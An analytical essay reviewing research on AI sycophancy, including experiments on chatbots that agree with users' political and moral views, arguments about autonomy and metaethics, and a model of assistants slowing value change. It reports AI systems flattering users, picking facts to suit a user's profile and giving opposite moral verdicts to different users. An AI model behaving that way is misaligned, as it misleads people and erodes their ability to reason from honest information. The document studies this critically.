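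However, the game is close to a worst case. Wason designed it so that the natural guesses lie inside the true rule, so an example that fits the guess can never expose the mistake. Political beliefs aren't usually built that way, and people have no loyalties at stake in a rule about numbers. No group played without an AI, so the 5.4-point rise is a change over time, not a comparison with people thinking alone. More people dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), but even if all the dropouts had kept their original confidence, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

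Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect could be weaker or stronger in politics. People hold stronger prior views there, which should make them harder to sway, but developers also train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

### Guns, abortion and immigration

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on political views, from three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question a second group's, and gave it no special instructions for a third. A control group talked with it about owning cats and dogs. The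 second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three more topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and Rathje and colleagues report that it also lowered certainty. If these are points on a 0-to-100 scale, a person who supports gun control at 80 would finish a little under 83 after one conversation with the agreeing chatbot. That change is small, but it took only a few minutes.

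The chatbot without instructions is the most relevant to ordinary use. Rathje and colleagues predicted that it would make people more extreme, but it had no significant effect. Batista and Griffiths cite the study as support for the idea that language models' sycophantic tendencies raise confidence, while a paper by two economists, discussed below, cites it as finding no effect of standard models. The economists' reading is accurate on extremity. Iyer infers that ordinary GPT-4o didn't behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. Alternatively, it may have agreed with people mildly and changed their views too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

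The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested which part of a chatbot's agreement changes people's positions. Rathje and colleagues made two versions of both the agreeing and the disagreeable chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed with the participant. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeable one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed people's positions.

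That fits the Bayesian account well, since praise is not evidence but a selected fact looks like evidence. It also suggests that mirroring a user's views through selected facts may influence beliefs more than openly agreeing does. However, the experiment compared agreeing chatbots with disagreeable ones. If the disagreeable chatbot worked as it had in the first experiment, part of the gap must be due to opposing facts pulling people toward the middle.

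People were also poor at recognizing bias. They rated the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the example about deterrence, this mistake takes a user from 60% to 95%, because someone who believes the source is fair has no reason to discount what they hear.

### Thirty decisions with an ordinary assistant

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied what people chose as well as what they thought. About 1,500 Americans each worked through ten of 30 decision tasks. In one, they divided $3 between themselves and a stranger, knowing that the computer would double whatever they gave but might fail to deliver it. In others, they forecast a company's earnings, chose how much of a contest winner's prize to pass to the loser, or rated a policy that raises household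 incomes by $5,000 and causes 10% inflation.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. The study then randomly assigned them either to decide immediately or to chat first, for up to four minutes, with an assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The opening message of each chat included the participant's leaning. Some chats used a prompt meant to imitate ordinary consumer products, and others added an instruction to help the person feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

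The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticized. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 1.03 SD without a chat, and the ordinary assistant reduced it by 0.22 SD, about a fifth. Both sides moved toward each other by roughly equal amounts.

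This result contradicted the predictions of 82.3% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, who expected such an assistant to push the two sides further apart.

The estimated effect was toward less polarization in 25 of the 30 tasks, and it was no different in moral tasks than in others. Only one task, about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed a sign of more polarization.

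Sycophancy still mattered. With the extra instruction, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the pull toward the middle nearly disappeared. The gap was 0.03 SD smaller than without a chat, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Across tasks and versions, the share of supporting considerations was the best predictor of the effect on choices, and flattery was the worst. This is close to what Rathje and colleagues found when they separated facts from validation.

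An assistant that mostly argues for your side can still move you toward the other one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who lean one way have usually thought of the reasons for it already, so they learn little from a supporting argument and more from an opposing one. People may also discount the assistant's support because they expect it to agree with them. Suppose the user who is 60% confident about deterrence expects the assistant to offer support 90% of the time if the view is true and 70% of the time if it is false. One supporting argument raises their confidence only to 66%, but one objection lowers it to 33%, because an objection is stronger evidence when it comes from an assistant that usually agrees. It would take more than four supporting arguments to offset that one objection.

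We don't know whether participants reasoned this way, but they did learn something. On tasks with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 SD smaller after an ordinary chat than without one. The data also count against two other explanations. If annoyance at flattery had driven the result, more flattery should have increased the effect, but the effect shrank. If the chat had only given people time to think, its content shouldn't have mattered, but it did.

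Certainty rose by 0.14 SD on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 SD on the rest. For the ordinary assistant this looks healthy, at least where answers can be checked, because people also became more accurate. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but improved accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always significant. This is a milder form of what happened in the number game, and an experiment that measured only extremity would have missed it.

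### When facts and tone come apart

Two experiments from the second half of 2026 help separate the effects of what an assistant says from the effects of how pleasantly it says it. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Many Americans know little about this policy. People received search results from an AI that either favoured or opposed it, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes. The sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own, and people who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

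This isn't quite a test of mirroring, because the slant was assigned at random rather than matched to the user's opinion. It does show that a slanted answer can influence people who have few views of their own. It also qualifies the finding that validation without facts doesn't change attitudes. Perhaps a warm tone has some effect when people have little else to go on, but none on gun control, where they have already heard the arguments.

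Tone seemed not to matter when the subject was feminism, which is more familiar. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK took part in a study on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. In two versions of the chat, the model was assigned a stance to maintain but not instructed to persuade, and in another it was assigned no stance. Opinions shifted toward the model's assigned stance, and they shifted in a pro-feminist direction when it had none.

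Almost all of the conversations were sycophantic by the researchers' measure, which counted heavy softening of disagreement as well as agreement. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the chat but was not associated with any change of opinion. This null result is limited evidence because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

Users who talked to the model without a stance shifted, on average, in one direction on feminism. If the model had mirrored them, critics and supporters of feminism should each have moved further toward their own side. The one-way shift is what one would expect if the model's default slant outweighed its agreeable manner. A chatbot can flatter someone throughout a conversation and still lead them away from their original view.

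### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict disappears when ordinary assistants are considered separately from those instructed to agree. Neither Rathje and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant made people more extreme. Both found that an assistant instructed to agree could leave people more extreme than an ordinary one did. In the political experiments, people ended up more extreme than the control group, but in the decision tasks the instructions only cancelled the moderating effect of an ordinary chat.

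The remaining difference may be due to the strength of the instructions. Rathje's chatbot was instructed to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, whereas even the more sycophantic assistant in the decision tasks raised opposing considerations nearly a quarter of the time. In the deterrence example, one objection can undo several supporting arguments, so it matters a lot whether the assistant leaves out most of the opposing case or all of it.

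The effect probably also depends on the kind of question. Few people have a settled view on how many units a shop should stock when demand is uncertain, so a chat about it is likely to raise new points, many of which will count against their first hunch. Someone who has argued about abortion for 20 years has already heard the objections and has answers ready. That would weaken the moderating effect in politics, and it should weaken every other effect too, which fits the small shifts that Rathje and colleagues measured. Conlon and Schwardmann concede that sycophancy may have a larger effect on questions tied to people's identity, and they cite the political results as a sign of this. Iyer also describes experiments on personal quarrels, in which people who consulted an agreeing chatbot became more certain that they were right.

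The difference between attitudes and choices may explain the rest, but the evidence for this is thin. A mistaken choice in most of the 30 tasks cost people money, while an extreme answer on a survey costs nothing and can be a way of showing which side one is on. The decision experiment gives a hint of this, because the ordinary assistant moved people's choices toward the middle but did not significantly change their confidence that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned toward. Nobody has run the same assistant on the same political question and measured both what people say and what they do, such as whether they sign a petition or donate.

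The choice of comparison group can also change the conclusion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) collected 4,088 conversations about policy questions between people and six models. Opinions were significantly more polarized after the conversations than before them, but the increase compared with a control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time). The before-and-after change may partly come from thinking about the question or answering it twice, rather than from the chatbots. But a result this close to significance doesn't rule out that the chatbots contributed.

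There is no good evidence that a conversation with an ordinary assistant makes people more extreme, and decent evidence that it makes them more moderate in unfamiliar decisions. The evidence on certainty is more worrying. People became more certain with an ordinary model both in the number game, where they stayed wrong, and in the decision tasks, where they became more accurate. A question such as whether the state should abolish the death penalty has no agreed answer to check against, so neither the user nor a researcher can easily tell whether any added certainty is justified.

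All of this evidence comes from short conversations, mostly under 15 minutes. In the theory, the alarming results appear after dozens of rounds with the same agreeable source. A person whose assistant remembers their politics might have hundreds of slightly slanted conversations in a year. If each had a lasting effect, shifts too small to detect in one conversation could add up. They could equally fade by the next morning, or be offset by everything else the person reads and hears.

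### Do people want an assistant that agrees?

Even a small effect would be more worrying if users kept choosing the most agreeable assistant and companies kept supplying it. The two main studies seem to conflict here too. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. Agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly for traits such as intelligence and empathy, which may have added to the chatbots' appeal. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again.

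One study compared agreement with a chatbot meant to challenge people, and the other compared agreement with even more agreement. Both results make sense if people like moderate support but don't enjoy quarrels or fawning. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that companies have already found roughly the level of agreement users like best. In their tasks, money also depended on a good answer, so people had a reason to value usefulness over comfort that someone talking about immigration after a bad day at work doesn't have.

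Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and about two thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. Sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and the rise was small enough to be chance. If the trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version of the assistant that left choices no more polarized than having no chat.

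Frequent AI users didn't seem especially vulnerable. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, and people were somewhat less likely to want the chatbot's help with moral tasks than with other kinds. That counts against a spiral in which heavy users seek out agreement on the questions where it misleads them most. But a company can still make an assistant too agreeable, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

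There is less evidence about whether people would accept slightly less agreement than they get now. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, and the disagreeable chatbot in the political experiments is a poor substitute because it was meant to challenge people. Users might well find an even-handed assistant more useful than one that argues with them and almost as pleasant as one that agrees.

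## Does mirroring respect a person's autonomy or undermine it?

Much of the dispute over mirroring is about autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs and choices by reasons one can examine and endorse. Defenders argue that an assistant that starts from a user's values leaves the user in charge, while critics argue that an assistant takes a decision away from users when it adjusts the facts to fit those values without telling them. Neither users' approval nor the experiments on extremity can settle this, because someone can lose control over how they form a belief even if they like the assistant and the belief itself stays the same.

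### The case for leaving people's values alone

Suppose the supporter of the death penalty is a retired nurse who has thought about the subject for decades. Nobody elected or appointed an AI company to judge her values. If its assistant treats her view as a mistake to fix, the company is using a product to steer her moral opinions, and those of millions of other people, when she only came for help. The company can't claim to be just passing on settled knowledge, because thoughtful people have disagreed about capital punishment for centuries.

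People already expect professionals to work within a client's values. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, a good doctor explains the risk and then looks for the best treatment without blood, rather than arguing about the Bible. A speechwriter works from the candidate's platform without first asking the candidate to defend it. Similarly, an answer that questions whether God exists would be little help to someone who wants to vote in line with their faith. On this view, an assistant respects users by adapting to their values, and it patronises them if it insists on presenting every position.

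In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Caulfield argues that a rule that the model must always correct mistaken users can't work, because the model is sometimes wrong and "frankly you have the right to be wrong". He imagines a spreadsheet with AI in it. You enter next year's expected income, knowing that a contract is about to come through, and the software rejects the number because you earned half as much last year. Then it sends you to a Wikipedia page on human biases. When Caulfield was building a film tool, he described a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was on his television at that moment, and got the response that he had probably misremembered it.

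This is a good argument for trusting users about things they know better than the model does, such as what is on their television and, usually, what they value. But they don't know better than the model whether executions deter murder. Caulfield doesn't claim otherwise, since he wants a chatbot to mention that a conspiracy isn't real and thinks people often welcome corrections about money and health. His argument is a much better reason for leaving unchallenged the nurse's belief that murderers deserve to die than for slanting a summary of the deterrence research.

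The wider case also has a gap, because even if an assistant has no standing to correct the nurse's values, it doesn't follow that it should agree with her or leave out facts she would dislike. It can give an even-handed answer without correcting anyone's values. Even John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* is the classic statement of anti-paternalism, objected to forcing people to act for their own good but thought it proper to argue with them.

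A defender of mirroring can reply that an even-handed answer isn't neutral to someone with a firm commitment, because it presents that commitment as one option among several. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the request is explicitly based on the commitment, as in the question about voting in line with one's faith. But in that case the assistant can reason from a premise the user has stated, which isn't mirroring.

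The comparison with professionals also supports the critics in one respect. A lawyer argues the client's side in court, but the American Bar Association's model rules require the lawyer to give a candid opinion when the client asks in private how strong the case is. An assistant answering a user's sincere question is in a similar position to the lawyer advising a client in private.

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant does anything wrong by not challenging a user's views. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, a small experiment on moral dilemmas by Ryu, Kim and colleagues, treats an assistant as sycophantic both when it agrees with the user and when it withholds a challenge so as not to impose on them. An anti-paternalist would call withholding the challenge polite. Which description fits surely depends on what the user asked for.

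### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief or choice a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's answer, in a 1971 article, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also wish not to crave it. If the craving leads them to take the drug, they act on a desire they don't want to act on, and in that sense their will isn't free. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea into an account of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and values and then accept them or try to change them.

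On this account, an assistant should respect the values that a user stands by. The nurse may have concluded after long thought that some murderers deserve to die. Another supporter of the death penalty may be furious about a murder in the news and wish they were less vengeful. The two could send the assistant identical messages. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about preferences in general. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same to an observer whether they do so out of ambition or because of social pressure. The researchers want AI systems to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. An assistant that mirrors whatever a user types doesn't make this distinction, so it would encourage the angry supporter's vengefulness even though they wish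 they felt less of it.

A well-known weakness of endorsement is that a person may sincerely endorse views that somebody else has arranged for them to hold. Dworkin therefore added a condition he called procedural independence, which requires the person's reflection to be free of influences, such as manipulation or hypnosis, that subvert their critical faculties. One rough test of whether unannounced tailoring breaks this condition is to imagine telling the nurse that the answer left out wrongful convictions because her profile described her as a supporter. If she doesn't mind, the tailoring probably did little harm to her autonomy on this theory. If she feels cheated, she has a complaint, even if she still supports the death penalty.

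Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in their work on moral responsibility, ask whether the process behind a person's choice responds to reasons, or roughly, whether the person would think differently if there were good reason to. Suppose a strong new study finds that executions don't deter murder. An even-handed assistant would tell the nurse about it so she could revise her view, but a mirroring one may never mention it, and her view would then stay the same whatever the study had found.

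The nurse's own reasoning is sound in this example, and the theory is about her faculties, not her sources. One could therefore say that she is still autonomous and merely badly informed, like anyone who reads a single newspaper. But a newspaper prints the same thing for everyone, so its readers can learn its slant and allow for it. The slant of a tailored answer depends on the reader, who will have trouble discovering it by reading more answers from the same assistant.

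The effect on autonomy also depends on how much the assistant tailors its answers. If the shift is as small as the one Princeton researchers measured in ChatGPT's election answers, users presumably still see most of the opposing reasons.

### Flattery, self-knowledge and dignity

Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, object to sycophancy as a whole, not only to the facts it leaves out. They begin with the need for accurate information. A general who asks whether a division is ready for combat needs a straight answer, and so does someone choosing a job or a medical treatment. Turner, an ethicist, makes the same point in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, and adds that flattery may have more effect coming from a computer because users half-consciously regard computers as more objective than people.

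The rest of Eisikovits and Turner's argument applies even when nobody gets a fact wrong. They argue that you never quite know whether a very obliging companion's kindness is sincere, and that this doubt spoils the conversation. Constant praise also makes it harder to see your own weaknesses and blind spots, so you know your own mind less well. They draw on Aristotle, for whom the best kind of friendship rests on trust and equality. A flatterer can't offer either, because he hides the truth and puts himself beneath the person he flatters. They also worry that people who spend much time with such a companion pick up the wrong habits for human relationships, which involve friction and boredom.

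These are arguments rather than measurements, and they concern praise more than politics. The point about self-knowledge applies best to politics. To find out whether her view holds up, the nurse has to see it challenged, and an assistant that only agrees can't challenge it. The point about doubt applies less well, because most users don't seem to feel any. In Rathje's political experiments, people thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased. Users may become suspicious mainly when the flattery is heavy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people found excessive agreement from a very friendly chatbot inauthentic or manipulative.

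Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that people offend their own dignity when they treat a chatbot as a moral equal. Respect between people is reciprocal, in that each recognizes the other as someone who can make claims and answer for their actions. A chatbot imitates the language of such exchanges but lacks the moral and rational capacities to take part in them. Someone who treats it as a partner in a moral conversation therefore gives it recognition it can't return, and fails to respect themselves. On this view, giving a chatbot plain commands is fine, but asking it for advice isn't.

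The argument doesn't count against mirroring in particular, because an even-handed assistant does no better by this standard than an agreeing one. At most, mirroring makes the mistake more tempting, because agreement can feel like being recognised by someone who understands. I expect many people would also doubt the premise. Travellers consult maps and guidebooks without honouring them as equals, and a person could consult a chatbot the same way.

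Caulfield recommends roughly that. He thinks chatbots have no opinions, only "fancy search results" that look like opinions because of the chat format, and he wants designers to weaken the impression that someone is speaking. If they succeeded, users would have less reason to treat the software as an equal, and probably less reason to enjoy its agreement.

### Advisers that reason from the user's own principles

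In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose an AI adviser that takes the user's own moral principles into account instead of applying a single morality to everyone. They adapt it from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge whose approval settles what is right, and it would be as disinterested, dispassionate and consistent as that judge. They argue that it would respect people's moral autonomy and even enhance it, by making up for the limits of human moral psychology.

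This resembles mirroring but can work in the opposite direction. A mirroring assistant guesses the nurse's verdict and picks facts to support it, while such an adviser takes her principle as given and uses the facts to reach a verdict. Suppose she tells the adviser that the state may kill only if doing so saves innocent lives. The adviser would review the deterrence research, and if it found no good evidence that executions save lives, it would tell her that her own principle counts against the death penalty.

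*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main objections to an adviser that only helps people follow principles they already accept. Such an adviser could become an echo chamber for their moral views, in the sense that they hear their own views back, without the distrust of outsiders that the term implies in politics. It could also do little to improve someone whose principles are bad. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that it must refuse some principles, such as maximizing the suffering of others. But deciding which principles to refuse requires a moral stance, which letting users supply the principles was meant to avoid. Galatolo and colleagues also object that the user receives the result of the reasoning without taking part in it.

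Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer to the echo-chamber objection, because they want the adviser to help people reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person's principles fit their judgments about particular cases. In the wide kind, the principles have also held up against rival principles and the arguments for them, so an adviser that aims at it has to present opposing views. Deciding which principles to rule out also seems a less serious problem than it first looks, since an adviser could exclude a few monstrous ones and still allow for both sides of nearly every real political disagreement.

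Lara and Deckers propose a bigger change, a "Socratic" adviser with no preset values that helps people reason better. As *Rage against the authority machines* describes it, the adviser would supply evidence, point out vague concepts and inconsistencies, and detect biases that distort a judgment, while the user deliberates. Galatolo and colleagues favour this approach but complain that its proponents don't specify how the adviser should reason. In 2025 they tested open models on moral reasoning and found wide differences between models and persistent weaknesses.

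A Socratic adviser could still mirror a user's views. It has to choose which facts to supply and which inconsistencies to mention, and it could make those choices to fit the user's politics. If it questions only the other side's arguments, the user might keep all their beliefs and feel they had reasoned rigorously.

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* takes personalization further by proposing to adapt a language model to text about a person's ethical views and decisions, so that it can serve as their "digital ethical twin". This is closer to what memory already does in commercial assistants. But a model that infers the nurse's principles from years of her writing may get them wrong, or keep applying principles she no longer holds. The proposal allows for changing values, so a lot depends on how quickly the twin adapts to them.

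### When the profile falls behind the person

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents a mathematical model of this problem. Each simulated person has a set of values, represented as a point in space, and an assistant that keeps a running estimate of those values. Society also has a point, which represents the values that work best under current conditions and moves as conditions change. At every step, people shift a little toward society's point as they learn from experience. Their friends' values and the assistant's estimate, which reflects what they used to think, also pull on them. The assistant then moves its estimate a little closer to their current values.

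For one person without friends, in a society that changes at a steady speed, the equations have a simple solution. The person ends up following society at a constant distance:

distance = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

where v is the speed of social change, w is how quickly the person learns from it, α is how strongly the assistant pulls and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate. Without an assistant's pull, α is 0 and the distance is v/w. In the default settings w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1, so the assistant doubles the distance. In terms of time, someone who would have been 20 steps behind society is 40 steps behind. If the assistant updates its estimate five times as fast, the delay falls to 24 steps. If it pulls five times as hard instead, the delay grows to 120.

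Simulations of sudden change gave similar results. After a very large shock, a population with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, whereas in one with a strong pull (α = 0.5), people's values remained badly out of date. People there also kept using their assistants, because the model assumes that people use an assistant as long as its estimate matches their own values. They therefore get no warning when both are out of date, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". In a version of the model where institutions adapt to what people value, the assistants also slow down social change.

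All of this depends on assistants pulling people toward their earlier values, which the model assumes without data from real people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, an ordinary assistant had information about which way people were leaning and still moved them the other way, which suggests that such assistants may not exert this pull. So I would treat the result as a warning about what a strong pull could do, not as a forecast.

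In the model, falling behind society is also a loss, so someone who refuses to follow their country into cruelty would score as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that people ought to adapt, and they acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

A delay is therefore not in itself a loss of autonomy, but it becomes one if the nurse would have changed her mind for reasons she accepts and the assistant, relying on a three-year-old profile, keeps giving her the old reasons instead. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should give weight to their past, present and future selves when they choose. An assistant that learns only from old conversations gives all the weight to the past self. Having the company choose the assistant's values wouldn't solve this, because in an extension of the model those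 values pull everyone toward a single norm.

### Two requests

Suppose the nurse asks for the best argument for keeping the death penalty, for a debate with her brother. The assistant gives her only that side. She chose this, so it passes the endorsement test. She also knows the assistant would have supplied an argument whether or not it was sound, so she has no reason to treat getting one as evidence. Even by van der Rijt's standard, she has given a command rather than sought moral advice. She might forget this and be persuaded by her own notes, but adults run that risk whenever they prepare a case. As long as the facts are accurate, I can't find a good objection from autonomy, and an unrequested lecture about the other side would be mildly insulting.

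Now suppose she asks whether her state should abolish the death penalty, and the assistant gives her accurate facts picked to suit her profile. The anti-paternalist case is much weaker here. Her right to be wrong is a right to make her own mistakes, and the assistant has made part of this mistake for her by choosing her evidence. It also wasn't acting as her advocate, since she was the one who wanted an opinion. She may have wanted an answer that starts from her values, but then the assistant could have said in one sentence that it was giving her one.

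A single mirrored answer wrongs the user only slightly, because she can ask a follow-up question, ask for the other side or read something else. These options matter less if she doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

Many real requests fall between the two. "Why should we keep the death penalty?" could come from someone preparing a speech or from someone wondering whether we should. People often phrase sincere questions in a leading way, so an assistant that treats every leading question as a request for one side will mirror people who never asked it to. The anti-paternalist and the critic of mirroring disagree about whether this is worse than giving people counterarguments they didn't want. I lean toward briefly mentioning the main opposing consideration, because the speechwriter can read it in a few seconds and it could matter a good deal to the other user.

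### What disclosure and consent would change

Much of the objection to silently tailoring facts is that the user isn't told. If the nurse knows that an answer depends on her profile and is happy with that, the assistant hasn't deceived her, and Dworkin's condition is much easier to meet. The right to be wrong also becomes a stronger defence, because she is exercising it knowingly.

However, a general notice in a settings menu may not achieve this. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice when an assistant is agreeing with them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, describes a study in which participants found sycophantic and balanced answers equally "neutral", and rated the sycophantic ones as more trustworthy. In one example, a user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed.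 The model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Someone who has agreed to personalized answers in general may not recognize that a reply like this is personalized.

An assistant can't tell the nurse exactly which considerations it is leaving out without including them. So she can consent to one-sided facts only in general terms, by agreeing to hear the case for her side, and her request is then much like the one for debating notes.

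Some objections still apply after she has consented. Knowing that an assistant will always agree doesn't show her where she is wrong, so Eisikovits and Turner's point about self-knowledge still holds. Her beliefs also remain less responsive to reasons than they could be. But these are reasons for her to choose a different assistant, much as there are reasons to read more than one newspaper. It would be strange to override her informed choice to protect her autonomy. The dignity argument also still applies, because it doesn't depend on concealment.

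Consent helps least with the delay that Tomašev and colleagues describe. If the nurse turned personalization on five years ago, she agreed to answers that suited her values then. Her values may have changed since, or be changing now, and the old profile could make that harder for her to notice. Her agreement would mean more if the assistant showed her its profile of her values from time to time and let her correct it.

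## Can agreeing with a moral view be a mistake, and who else is affected?

A common defence of mirroring is that moral views can't be wrong, because there are no moral facts that could make them false. An assistant that agrees that Nice is the capital of France leaves the user with a false belief. If it agrees that murderers deserve to die, the user only keeps an opinion. On this argument, agreeing with a moral view may be uninformative, but it can't lead anyone into error.

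This argument belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and whether anything makes them true. If it succeeds and no moral view is correct, then neither is the view that companies ought to respect their users' values. So defenders of mirroring can't use the argument to show that mirroring is better than an even-handed answer, or even better than a lecture.

### What follows if there are no moral facts

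Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, just as some claims about geology are. Suppose one user thinks a particular abortion was wrong and another thinks the same abortion was permissible. If realism is right, an assistant that agrees with both has endorsed at least one false view. Accepting realism wouldn't show anyone, including AI companies, which view is false. Either user could be wrong, and the assistant's agreement is no more evidence for their view than it was in the deterrence example.

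*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) defines relativism as the view that the truth of moral judgments varies with people's cultural, social or individual perspectives. If the relevant standards are cultural, users can be mistaken about what their own society's standards require, and an assistant that agrees with them confirms the mistake. If the standards are the user's own, users can still be mistaken, because people often misapply their own standards. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) retells the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing it unless it is blatant. When Peter decides that a remark wasn't sexist, he can be wrong by his own standards, and a mirroring assistant would tell him he was right.

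A relativist could rule out moral error altogether only by saying that whatever a person thinks is right at the moment is right for them. Then anyone who asked "Was that wrong of me?" would already have the answer, and it would be hard to explain why people ask.

Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe anything. On their view, someone who calls the death penalty wrong is expressing disapproval, roughly as a crowd does by booing. Lu explains that theories of this kind still allow for moral reasoning, although expressivism looks like the most promising theory for a defender of mirroring because a boo can't be false. One approach treats moral reasoning as a logic of attitudes, in which words like "if" express attitudes toward combinations of other attitudes. A person who disapproves of every policy that kills innocent people, and who supports the death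 penalty knowing that it will sometimes do so, has attitudes that clash.

Under quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn's version of expressivism, people can still call moral statements true or false in a minimal sense. A quasi-realist can say "I might be wrong about this", meaning roughly that they might change their mind if they were better informed or more perceptive. Many people who ask for moral advice seem to think they might be wrong in this way.

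Error theorists come closest to the slogan that there are no moral facts. They think that moral statements are claims about objective moral facts, and that these claims are false because no such facts exist. This theory doesn't support mirroring either. If it is true, an assistant says something false whether it agrees that abortion is wrong or that women have a moral right to it. Hills points out that someone who accepted that there was no moral truth, and no justified moral belief, should surely stop making moral judgments. An assistant designed on that principle would decline to take any side, including the user's.

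### Mistakes that don't depend on moral truth

Many moral opinions rest on factual beliefs. Someone may support the death penalty because they think executing a prisoner costs less than a life sentence, although most American studies have found the opposite. If an assistant backs their position without mentioning the costs, they keep a belief that is false whichever theory of ethics is right.

People can also hold moral views that conflict with each other. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that abortion is wrong because human life is sacred, and in June that the state should execute murderers. The two views are consistent if only innocent life is sacred, as many people believe. Likewise, someone who defends abortion because people should control their own bodies, but also wants compulsory vaccination, needs to explain why the two cases differ, and may well be able to. A mirroring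 assistant would agree with each view as it came up, so neither user would have to work out whether their views are consistent.

Other moral views don't last. A man who is furious with his brother may be sure on Tuesday that he owes his brother nothing, and by Friday think he only believed it because he was angry. If an assistant agreed with him on Tuesday and he sent a cruel letter, then by his own later judgment he made a mistake, whether or not there are moral facts.

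This doesn't cover everyone. The retired nurse may know the evidence, have made her views consistent and still stand by them. If there is no moral truth, agreeing with her that murderers deserve to die isn't a mistake, and the defender of mirroring is right about her. But someone who has never considered an objection could send the assistant the same message, and mirroring tends to keep objections out of the conversation.

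### Two users, two verdicts

An assistant might tell Anna that abortion is wrong and, an hour later, tell Beth that it is permissible, in each case because the user seems to think so. A person who did this would be lying to at least one of them, or would have no opinion and be pretending to have one. Whether a language model has beliefs that it could misreport is debatable, so "lie" may be the wrong word for what the assistant does. But Anna and Beth can be misled either way, because each takes the answer as an assessment of abortion when her own opinion decided it. If they compared conversations, both would have reason to trust the assistant less.

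In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in personal disputes. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side, then asked eleven models whether each narrator was at fault. On average, the models judged both narrators not at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

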